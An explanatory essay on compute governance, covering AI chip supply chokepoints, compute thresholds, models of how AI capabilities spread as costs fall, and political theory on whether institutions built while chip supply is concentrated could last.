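# Building AI Governance That Lasts While the Chip Supply Is Still Concentrated

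## AI supply chokepoints and the case for building on them now

AI governance is the set of laws, norms, institutions and technical arrangements that societies use to try to steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. One branch, compute governance, works through the hardware that supplies compute, or processing power. Developers of advanced AI need tens of thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for AI work in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100. Very few firms can make these chips or the machines that produce them. A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that they can restrict or monitor everyone downstream.

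Since 2022 the United States has used several of these chokepoints to keep advanced chips out of China. Some strategists also want to use them to put in place rules, equipment and institutions that will keep working after control of the supply has spread. It is hard to tell which of these would last.

### Training, inference and FLOP

Developers create a model through training, in which software adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, as it processes vast amounts of data. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. A single training run uses far more compute than a single answer, but the total for all answers can be large. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that most AI compute already went to inference.

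Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ of these a second at its peak, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10,000 of these chips nearly four months. It would take longer in practice because real runs fall well short of the peak.

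A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Regulators use compute as a proxy for capability because general-purpose models tend to improve with more training compute. The proxy works less well for specialised systems. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human expert, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train.

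### From the lithography machine to the cloud

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in 2019 that a state with authority over a central point in a network can deny others access to it and watch what passes through. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies their idea to the AI supply chain, where the balance between denying access and watching changes from step to step.

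Lithography prints circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that use it. Each one is about the size of a school bus and weighs some 180 tonnes, according to DutchNews.nl (2026), and ASML builds them in small numbers. They are easy to withhold and, unlike copies of software, fairly easy to count. In June 2026 US officials raised the possibility that one had reached China. Shah, Dey and Peverieri, in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, quote the company's reply that it had never shipped an EUV machine, or any part designed specially for one, to China. All About Industries' *ASML Reportedly Delivers Chip Machinery to China* adds that ASML, by its own count, had 314 machines in operation worldwide and 26 retired, with none in China.

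Chip factories, or fabs, use these machines to make logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the dies in advanced AI chips. The company running a fab knows who ordered each design, so a government can use the fab as a checkpoint. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, requires fabs and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under those controls if its designer lacks approved or authorised status. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption.

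The dies then go to advanced packaging, where TSMC has about 90% of the market. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes TSMC's process, CoWoS, which places the logic die and stacks of memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with denser wiring than ordinary packaging allows. The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply it in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM, measured by value, went to four AI chip designers, who used only about 12% of the advanced logic dies. A government that wants to estimate or limit AI chip output will therefore learn more from packaging and memory than from wafers, most of which go into other products.

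Buyers can also weaken a refusal to sell by stockpiling before it takes effect, as Chinese companies reportedly did with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States announced limits on HBM sales to China in December 2024. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled 7 million Samsung HBM chips in the month before the limits took effect.

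Chip design matters for governance because designers decide what goes into the hardware and into the firmware, the low-level software that runs it. A government that wants every chip to report its location therefore has to go through them. Nvidia supplies most AI chips, and Google, AMD and Amazon design others. Customers cannot easily switch to a rival's chips because they may have to rewrite software and retrain engineers, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes.

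Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, instead of owning them. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because it bills for them, but it usually cannot see what the customer computes. It can also cut off a customer's access at any time, which nobody can do with an ordinary chip that has already left the country. The November 2026 rule extends US controls to these rentals by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, even if the data centre is in a third country. BIS (2026) presented the change as aligning the treatment of remote access with the controls on physical shipments.

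Akimitsu compares the steps in the AI supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a standard measure in competition law. It adds up the squares of each supplier's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud computing scores 1,410, HBM 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography 10,000. The steps with the most leverage are thus the ones where it is hardest to target. ASML, the only EUV supplier, can deny a whole country its machines but doesn't know what anyone will compute with the chips. A cloud company can single out one customer, but that customer can switch to another provider.

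No government controls the whole supply chain. The United States leads in design, software and cloud services but relies on Asia for fabrication, memory and packaging. ASML depends on specialist makers of optics and lasers. American leverage depends largely on allies, which helps explain an April 2026 US legislative proposal, reported by Verdict, that would require allied countries to coordinate their export restrictions with Washington's. China also has chokepoints. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States.

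### Why hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms

The case for governing AI through compute comes largely from Sastry and colleagues. Their market figures are out of date, but later proposals still start from their argument, which rests on three properties of compute and one property of the market that supplies it.

Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and needs a large building, cooling equipment and a grid connection. Someone could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, but the physical traces are hard to erase altogether. Even when a data centre is visible, observers cannot tell from that alone which models run there. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two users cannot have the same processing capacity at the same time. And it is quantifiable, because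 inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations a second each performs.

Data and algorithms lack most of these properties. Once someone has published an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Skilled people are also essential, but their talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may control them. The paper rates compute "high" on all four properties and no other input on more than one. These ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements. Several of the authors worked at OpenAI, and *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and two more of the paper's nineteen contributors, calls suspicion for that reason "healthy".

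The fourth property, a concentrated supply chain, depends on the market, while the others depend on the physical hardware. If twenty countries made advanced AI chips, a large data centre would draw as much power as before, and inspectors could still count its processors, but one government, or a few acting together, could no longer decide who gets chips and on what conditions. Forms of compute governance that need only the physical properties of the hardware could therefore outlast those that need the market to stay as it is.

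### The argument and its gaps

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives a plain recent statement of the strategy: the chip features that take longest to develop must be in place before the manufacturing leverage needed to mandate them has spread. The thought is older. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, introduced their interview with Heim, one of the lead authors of the 2024 paper, by suggesting that a home computer might match a specialised AI supercomputer of the day within a decade or two, and asking what should come after. Written out, the argument runs:

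1. A few firms and countries control steps that advanced AI cannot do without, which gives governments leverage now.
2. That leverage will erode.
3. Some of the things governments can install with it will keep working, and stay worth having, after it has eroded.
4. Therefore governments should install those things now.

The supply chain bears out the first premise, provided that "governments" means a coalition that holds together.

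Two processes drive the second. One is the spread of supply. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese researchers had built a prototype EUV machine, and TrendForce, a market-research firm, describes Chinese production of an older type of lithography machine. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* shows the Chinese memory maker CXMT growing from 4% to 10% of the market for ordinary memory in the year to mid-2026. These signs suggest that supply will become less concentrated but not when, because a prototype is a long way from a production line. The other process is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, which lowers the compute needed for a given capability. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, point out that the same progress helps the largest investors push the frontier forward. Control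 over who can reach a fixed level of capability may therefore fade well before control over who leads.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is an empirical claim about particular measures and may hold for only some of them.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on three more conditions. First, there must be enough time. Ansari cites an estimate that metering built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in all. Second, using the leverage must not destroy it. In a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues, which Ansari discusses, overly strict export controls can backfire by speeding up a rival's own chip industry. Third, acting early must be better than waiting. A government that installs a measure now commits itself before it knows what it will need, and a badly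 chosen measure can be as hard to remove as a good one.

### What governments might install, and how to judge it

Such lasting investments are called governance infrastructure, meaning the hardware features, procedures, institutions and norms that specific AI rules can rely on. Proposals for them fall into five kinds.

On-chip governance features are hardware or firmware functions that report on or limit where or how someone uses a chip. Verification regimes are the procedures that parties to an agreement have accepted for checking each other's compliance. Reporting duties require developers or cloud companies to tell a government about large training runs or clusters. Public expertise means government staff and public institutions that can test models and understand what companies tell them. International norms are shared expectations about how states and developers should behave, whether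 or not a treaty backs them.

To judge any such measure, it helps to ask separately whether concentrated supply is necessary for a government to install it, for it to keep operating, and for it to be worth having.

An export ban on AI chips depends on concentrated supply for as long as it is in force. A country can withhold chips only if it has authority over the main suppliers, and the ban works only while the target cannot buy equivalent chips elsewhere. Once the target can, the exporting country loses sales and denies the target very little.

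A trained inspectorate may not need a concentrated chip supply. A government can recruit engineers and teach them to audit a data centre whoever makes the chips inside. Their right of entry comes from domestic law or, abroad, from the consent of the host state, which is also the basis for International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections of nuclear sites. Their work could become more valuable as supply spreads, because there would be more sites to understand and no supplier able to restrict access to chips. But inspectors who find data centres by asking Nvidia for its customer list do depend on concentration, while those who look for heavy power use depend on dangerous training continuing to need large facilities.

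Many governance proposals would only partly outlast the concentrated chip supply. One example is location verification, which checks that a chip is where its owner says it is. A government can mandate it most easily while a handful of designers supply nearly everyone. Chips already sold might remain verifiable for years after the supply spreads to more designers, unless verification relies on servers or keys that the original designer has to maintain. But verification becomes less useful as it covers a smaller share of the world's computing power, and that share falls with every chip made without the feature.

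## What models of diffusion predict about compute-based rules

Rules based on compute become less effective as developers need less compute to reach a given capability. Several models describe how quickly this happens and who benefits. Their predictions differ on how long the biggest spenders keep their lead, but all imply that a capability that is very expensive today will be cheap later.

### Access, performance and the critical period

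Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets for each dollar spent on training compute. It rises as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

Rising efficiency has two effects. The access effect lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect increases the performance a given budget can buy, which also helps the largest investors. Suppose a large investor trains the first model that can automate cyberattacks. A mid-sized company can later afford to reproduce it, but by then the large investor may have found a second, more dangerous capability. Eventually a group of hobbyists can afford to reproduce the first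 model too.

The critical period is the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors. During this period, governments have only a few firms to supervise and can prepare defences, provided those firms report what they have found. Limiting access to chips can lengthen the critical period, but in this model it cannot make the period last forever, because efficiency keeps rising.

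The model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that all developers share the same improvements, and that each has access only to models it trains itself. But the largest investors have raised their spending faster than others, which widens their lead. The lead narrows where performance has a ceiling, because latecomers can catch up. For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute barely improves it.

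### How fast the cost falls

Suppose a training run costs $100 million, and each year hardware price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3. The cost of the same capability then falls by a factor of 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 each year. After three years it is $100 million ÷ 4.2³, or about $1.35 million, which a mid-sized company could pay.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language models released up to 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reached a similar figure, about 3.5, using a different method. Other recent estimates are higher. After a review of the literature, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation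 in Berkeley, studied models from 2023 to 2025. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found rates of 16 to 60, depending on the averaging method, and predicted about 20 for the following year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Origin of the rate | Cost of the $100 million run after three years | Time until a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP needs only 10²⁵ |
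|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | $4.6 million | 3 years 4 months |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | $1.35 million | 2 years 1 month |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | $36,000 | 1 year |
| 20× | MIRI's expectation | $4,600 | 9 months |
| 60× | MIRI's highest estimate | $170 | 7 months |

The last column leaves out hardware because compute thresholds are measured in operations, not dollars. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a regulator would have to lower the threshold at the same rate to keep covering that capability.

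The bottom row can't be taken literally, because it extends over three years a rate that MIRI measured on few models over a short time. All the estimates are weak, as Epoch AI explains, because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. Much of the measured gain may also come from better data, including text that larger models generate. The usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into the larger model, so a small developer may be able to use less compute only after someone else has used much more.

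Some innovations also help more at larger scale, so small developers gain less from them than large ones do. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. AI companies also spend most of their compute on experiments rather than on final training runs. For both reasons, the table probably overstates how soon a newcomer could reproduce a frontier model unaided. Even so, at the slowest rate in the table, the compute needed for the final run falls by 95% in three years.

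### Whether the largest spenders keep their lead

Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to stay ahead unless they hit a performance ceiling. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will shrink the lead anyway. Their measure is loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls with training compute C according to

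L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

so each doubling of compute removes only about 10% of the loss that can still be removed.

Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers who both start with $1,000. One spends the same sum every year, while the other multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. For both, hardware improves 1.4 times a year and algorithms improve 2.8 times. With these values, the gap in loss widens for a little over three years and then shrinks, because the leader has little loss left to remove. After ten years the leader is spending about 340,000 times as much as the other developer, yet the gap is less than half its peak. They call the time when the gap is large a "governance window", because rules can then target a few organisations.

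The evidence for this is mixed. On one benchmark, the best models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (fragments of words) to run have quickly approached the best models at any price. A comparison by model size, a rough stand-in for training compute, was inconclusive and may show the gap widening. The formula describes how well models learn to predict human text, and the paper leaves open whether it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves.

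*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, finds that the answer depends on how one measures capability. It calls a metric "meek" if the gap between the big spender and the small one eventually shrinks to nothing, and "mighty" if it does not. It proves that any metric with an upper limit is meek. For most metrics without a limit, the gap closes only if the metric grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

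The same model can look weak or strong depending on the metric. A software engineer who checks an AI system's work every few hours cares about the share of tasks it gets right, which cannot exceed 100%, so a cheap model will eventually be good enough. Another engineer, who wants the system to complete the longest possible task alone, will keep paying for the best model because task length has no upper limit. In chess, a budget phone can already beat the world champion, so anyone who only wants to beat humans has no use for more compute.

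What a compute-based rule can achieve depends on the kind of harm. Some harms require only a fixed level of capability, such as guiding a novice through the key steps in making a biological weapon. Compute controls can delay the spread of that capability but not prevent it. Other harms depend on relative strength, as when attackers try to break into systems that defenders are constantly repairing. In those cases, an advantage in compute may last. Fogelson and colleagues add that even on meek metrics, the leaders may pull further ahead before the gap closes.

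### How capabilities slip past a training threshold

The critical period already looks short. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. In 2025 Epoch AI calculated that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, though the real lag may be longer because developers often tune small models to benchmarks. The lag in dangerous skills may also differ. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks.

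Falling costs alone would not produce a four-month lag between developers with very different budgets. If costs fall by a factor of 4.2 a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget needs about 19 months to match what the leader has now. If they fall by a factor of 14 (1.4 × 10), it needs about 10 months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that many Chinese and open-model companies face a roughly tenfold gap in compute.

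Part of the explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of several, though probably less than ten. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that developers can access other developers' models, but they leave this out of their basic model of diffusion.

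Leading companies can limit distillation by keeping their best models to themselves, and they can also keep their algorithmic advances secret. This secrecy lengthens the critical period but makes it harder to use, because governments cannot prepare for capabilities they do not know about.

AI systems that speed up AI research could change all these rates. Epoch AI expects that companies with the most chips could run the most automated researchers, which might widen their lead even if the gap in compute stayed the same. Any discoveries that leaked would also lower costs for everyone else. But Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up research and recombining the results could limit progress even with millions of automated researchers.

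A threshold on training compute also misses what developers do after training. They can make a finished model more capable without further training by letting it reason for longer or try many answers, which is called inference scaling. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute.

Distributed training weakens thresholds by splitting one large run across many clusters, each too small to attract monitoring. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), better hardware and training methods that need little bandwidth also let the same compute fit into smaller facilities, which are harder to find. Regulators could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, capping the memory of unmonitored ones or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but each step is more intrusive than watching a few large data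 centres.

Rule-makers can build a buffer against algorithmic progress into compute thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) does this in its proposal to monitor training runs from 10²² FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about a week. A tenfold buffer would last about two years if algorithms improve threefold each year, and one year if they improve tenfold.

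Limits on compute might slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations behind two leading open models. A cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of them. The count covers only published experiments, so it misses failed attempts. It also treats all innovations as equal, but a study described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Strict caps might therefore block some of the biggest advances while many smaller ones continued.

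### Barnett's closing window

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could lose the option of restraining AI development altogether. Barnett, who works at MIRI, considers a strict regime in which states would ban training above a compute threshold, move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes the threshold less effective. Barnett identifies fifteen developments, in four groups, that could make this harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

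| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance failures | Subversion of chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | – |
| Erosion of training thresholds | – | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling |
| Catastrophically dangerous models | – | – | Development; release; release of models that can act autonomously |
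| Political feasibility | Influence of AI companies; states' refusal of verification; weak deterrence | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | – |

Developing a dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse, even if nobody releases it, because its owner cannot prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. The parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and training leaves many copies on different machines. A model that took 10,000 chips or more to train can run on just a few chips.

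The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and the text is sometimes more pessimistic than the table. Barnett writes that a wide spread of AI hardware "might be effectively irreversible", but rates losing track of existing chips as only difficult to reverse. Barnett also grants that the measures matter less to governments that accept lower assurance, for example by relying on legal liability. Still, everything Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse concerns software or knowledge. Control of the chip supply helps most directly with tracking hardware and can only slow the rest.

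### Whether an unseen threshold is a reason to act early

Barnett argues that there will be no clear warning before a point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody can tell before training a model what it will be able to do. Barnett concludes that governments should act early.

That conclusion needs a further premise about the burden of acting early. Let p be the probability that governments lose the option of restraint if they wait another year, V the value of keeping it, and c the extra burden of acting now rather than in a year. If acting now would save the option, it is worthwhile when p × V is greater than c. Not knowing where the threshold lies makes p uncertain, but not necessarily high. The threshold might be years away, in which case governments could wait and design something better, or they might already have crossed it. The case for acting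 early is strong when the potential loss is large and permanent and the measure imposes little burden and is easy to undo.

Barnett's proposals differ widely on this test. Research on chip monitoring probably passes. Limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips takes away some of their independence, and keeping chipmaking equipment from other countries may encourage them to build their own. Barnett describes the proposals' present costs as relatively small but does not estimate them.

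*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a less obvious drawback that acting too soon can have, using a pause agreed between two countries. In the model, the follower is six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which closes about 11% of the capability gap each month. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up.

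If both countries stopped developing more capable models but their stock of compute kept doubling every six months, a country that secretly resumed development would progress faster the longer the pause had lasted. After a 24-month pause, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months, which would leave the leader much less time to respond. Deterring cheating would therefore take more and more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth. A pause that began too early could end before the systems it was meant to prevent became feasible.

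In some of Gan's scenarios, unilateral domestic limits reduce the leading country's own risk of catastrophe but raise the world's, because the follower catches up just when the technology is most dangerous.

Gan's model uses illustrative figures and a simplified account of politics. It treats each country as a single actor with fixed interests, and its cost of monitoring leaves out the danger of letting a rival see inside sensitive sites. The models of Pilz and colleagues and of Gundlach and colleagues leave out politics entirely, so none of these models can predict whether governments would agree to a pause or keep to it.

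Gan's model does support developing cheap monitoring well before governments decide whether to restrain anything. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the workable pause from 18.9 to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The work would need to start long in advance, because on-chip metering might take at least five and a half years. In that time, the cost of the $100 million training run would fall to about $37,000, even if algorithms improved only threefold a year.

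## What political theory says about institutions that outlast their founders' power

By the time on-chip metering is widespread, the United States and its allies may have less control over the chip supply. A government that starts now is betting that other countries and companies will keep the system when nobody can force them to. Political scientists have long argued about whether rules that a dominant state sets up can survive its decline.

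### Why members might keep a regime

When the Bretton Woods monetary system collapsed in the early 1970s, many observers thought American dominance was beginning to end, as Cohen recounts in *International Political Economy* (2008). They feared that the economic rules the United States had set up after 1945 would weaken if that dominance declined.

Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that international regimes could survive the decline of the power that founded them. A regime is the set of principles, rules and procedures that states expect one another to follow in a particular field, such as trade. Regimes are hard to set up because governments must negotiate terms, learn what others are doing and find ways to catch cheats. Once a regime exists, it gives its members information and regular contact between officials, which makes later agreements easier, so they may keep a regime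 that they could not have created.

Suppose a shared inspection system costs a country 30 units to set up and then brings it 4 units a year, after running costs. A government that looks five years ahead would not build it, because it would get back only 20 units. If a stronger state has already paid for the system, the same government will keep it, even if the benefit later falls to 1 unit a year.

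Keohane adds that governments deal with each other on many issues at once. A government that wants to protect its makers of nuts and bolts may decide not to, because breaking trade rules could make it harder to open foreign markets to its semiconductors.

This reasoning applies only where members share an interest. China gains nothing from an American ban on selling it chips, so it has no reason to help maintain the ban. It might gain from a system that let both countries check the size of each other's training runs.

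### Trading restraint for lasting rules

G. John Ikenberry, in *After Victory* (2000), asks why a state at the height of its power would build institutions that limit its own power as well as that of others. A state that wins a major war can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or try to turn its new advantage into a lasting order. Ikenberry argues that leading states increasingly tried to build such an order after 1815, 1919 and above all 1945. Between 1944 and 1951, the United States led the creation of the Bretton Woods institutions, the United Nations and NATO. In the bargain he describes, the leading state gives up some freedom to use its power. Weaker states, reassured that it will neither dominate nor abandon them, commit in return to rules that favour it in the long run.

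For AI, the United States might guarantee a supply of chips to countries that join a verification regime, and accept inspections of its own data centres. The guarantee matters most to countries that cannot buy chips elsewhere, which is a reason to offer it early. But Ikenberry points out that weaker states might wait for a better deal if they expect the leading state to lose power. China may do this, since it is building its own chip industry.

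Ikenberry expects binding institutions to hold better among democracies, because democracies can better reassure others that they will keep their commitments. His theory therefore offers less support for the agreement between the United States and China that many AI proposals would need. The historical parallel is also loose, because the leading states he describes acted after a war had destroyed the old order, whereas control over chips is an advantage in one industry.

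### How policies gather defenders

Within a country, the next government is often the threat to a policy. Executive Order 14110, which set reporting duties for AI developers, lasted only fifteen months. Paul Pierson, in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), explains why other choices become very hard to undo. In a process with increasing returns, each step in one direction makes another step the same way more likely.

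Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from one half to two thirds. By the hundredth draw, one more ball changes the odds by less than a percentage point. Early draws therefore affect the mix far more than later ones, and it settles at a ratio that nobody could have predicted.

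The economist Brian Arthur, whose work Pierson builds on, identified four conditions that produce this pattern: high set-up costs, learning through use, greater benefits when others make the same choice, and expectations about which option will win. A common standard for location verification could meet all four. Chip designers would pay to build it in, and auditors would learn to use it. Each country that accepted reports made under the standard would make them more useful to data-centre owners, who would then plan for the standard to last.

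Politics also makes reversal harder. A politician who changes course faces the drawbacks immediately, while the benefits often come after the next election. Some lawmakers limit their own control over an agency so that their opponents cannot take it over later.

However, an institution can survive without being useful. Pierson warns that increasing returns can lock in a worse option, and criticises theories, including Keohane's, that explain institutions by the functions they serve. A chip-monitoring standard could last for decades because everyone had adapted to it, even if it no longer reduced any serious risk.

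Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines what happened to major American reforms after they became law. According to Steve Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008), Patashnik chose reforms that served the general public but lacked the support of powerful interest groups. Many AI safety rules have the same weakness, since everyone benefits a little from avoiding a disaster while a few companies pay to comply.

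In a later brief, *Why Local Adaptation Policies Can Facilitate Sustainable Progress to Mitigate Climate Change* (2015), Patashnik describes how reforms can overcome this. They can weaken their opponents or move later decisions to another body, such as an independent agency. Most importantly, they can lead people and businesses to make investments they would lose if the policy ended.

The order in which costs and benefits arrive also matters. President Lyndon Johnson expected older Americans to mobilise to defend Medicare, their public health insurance, and Patashnik and Zelizer call the programme a tremendous political success. A 1988 reform of Medicare made older Americans pay premiums immediately for later benefits, and their protests led to its repeal, as the IBM Center for The Business of Government recounts.

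A law can also survive without the parts its designers valued most. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Patashnik cites the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health reform. Its popular protection for people with existing illnesses lasted, but Congress repealed several measures that economists had considered most important for controlling costs.

### The realist objection

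Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, doubt that international institutions have much independent effect. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), John Mearsheimer argues that states watch their relative power because no authority stands above them and none can be certain of another's intentions. He accepts that states cooperate, but argues that their institutions reflect the interests of the strongest and "matter only on the margins". If he is right, an AI agreement that rests on American control of chips will last about as long as that control.

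Keohane and Martin (1995) asked in reply why major states spend so much on institutions if those institutions make no difference. Mearsheimer attributed the spending to American policymakers' dislike of realism, which he said kept them from seeing how little institutions achieved.

The historical evidence is not decisive. Keohane concedes that the trade and monetary regimes weakened in the 1970s and that the United States broke the Bretton Woods rules in 1971, but the volume of industrial countries' exports fell only in the recessions of 1975 and 1982–83. Ikenberry points to NATO, which survived the collapse of the Soviet Union although many realists expected it to weaken.

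Neither case clearly shows an institution outlasting its founder's power. In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2016) recalls arguing in 1984 that the United States had already lost its hegemonic position, but in 2000 Ikenberry wrote that the country led its nearest rival by more than any leading state had in three centuries. NATO outlived the threat it was built to meet, but the United States, its strongest member, had become even more dominant.

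*The Outsiders*, an essay on countries that challenge the international order, falls between the two camps. It argues that membership in institutions has not restrained such countries and has often helped them find allies and gain leverage over trading partners. But membership can influence which strategies they choose. A verification regime might therefore change how China competes in AI without making it less determined to compete.

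Using a chokepoint as a weapon can also damage the institutions around it. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, found that a state able to monitor a network cannot always cut others off from it. The United States and its allies could do both in financial messaging, but on the internet the United States could gather information and had no domestic institutions that would let it demand the exclusion of other states.

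Farrell and Newman believe that such imbalances of power endure even as networks become denser. But they also expect targeted states to look for ways to counter them, and the obvious way is to build a substitute. China's effort to make its own chipmaking machines fits this, although China had reasons to want a chip industry before the export controls. The same could happen to a verification body. If it passed what it learned to the officials who enforce export controls, members who feared those controls would have good reason to leave.

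### Acting before anyone knows enough

The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "policy window" for a short period when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood come together. The window closes when attention moves on, so reformers need their proposals ready before it opens. Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, quoted by the Hoover Institution, made a similar point about the American deregulation of the 1970s. They argued that officials facing a crisis choose from existing ideas because "ideas mature too slowly". The economist Lucile Keyes argued for deregulating airlines in 1949, nearly thirty years before Congress did it.

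The case for building on chip chokepoints depends on governments acting while the supply is still concentrated. But a disaster that persuaded them to require chip monitoring might come only after they had lost the leverage to impose it. Engineers and lawyers can prepare by developing the technology and drafting the rules beforehand, but they cannot ensure that governments will have the political will and the leverage at the same time.

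Acting early also means acting with less knowledge. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change its course easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended choices that are easy to correct.

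Governments can reduce the apparent conflict between that advice and the search for lasting measures by making the institution durable and leaving its detailed rules open to change. A treaty that fixed a compute threshold for twenty years would soon be out of date, but one that gave an expert body lasting authority to reset the threshold could keep up with better algorithms. Patashnik likewise writes that the most durable reforms keep their core principles while they develop. But a body with the power to tighten a threshold can usually loosen it too.

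### Durability against immediate benefit

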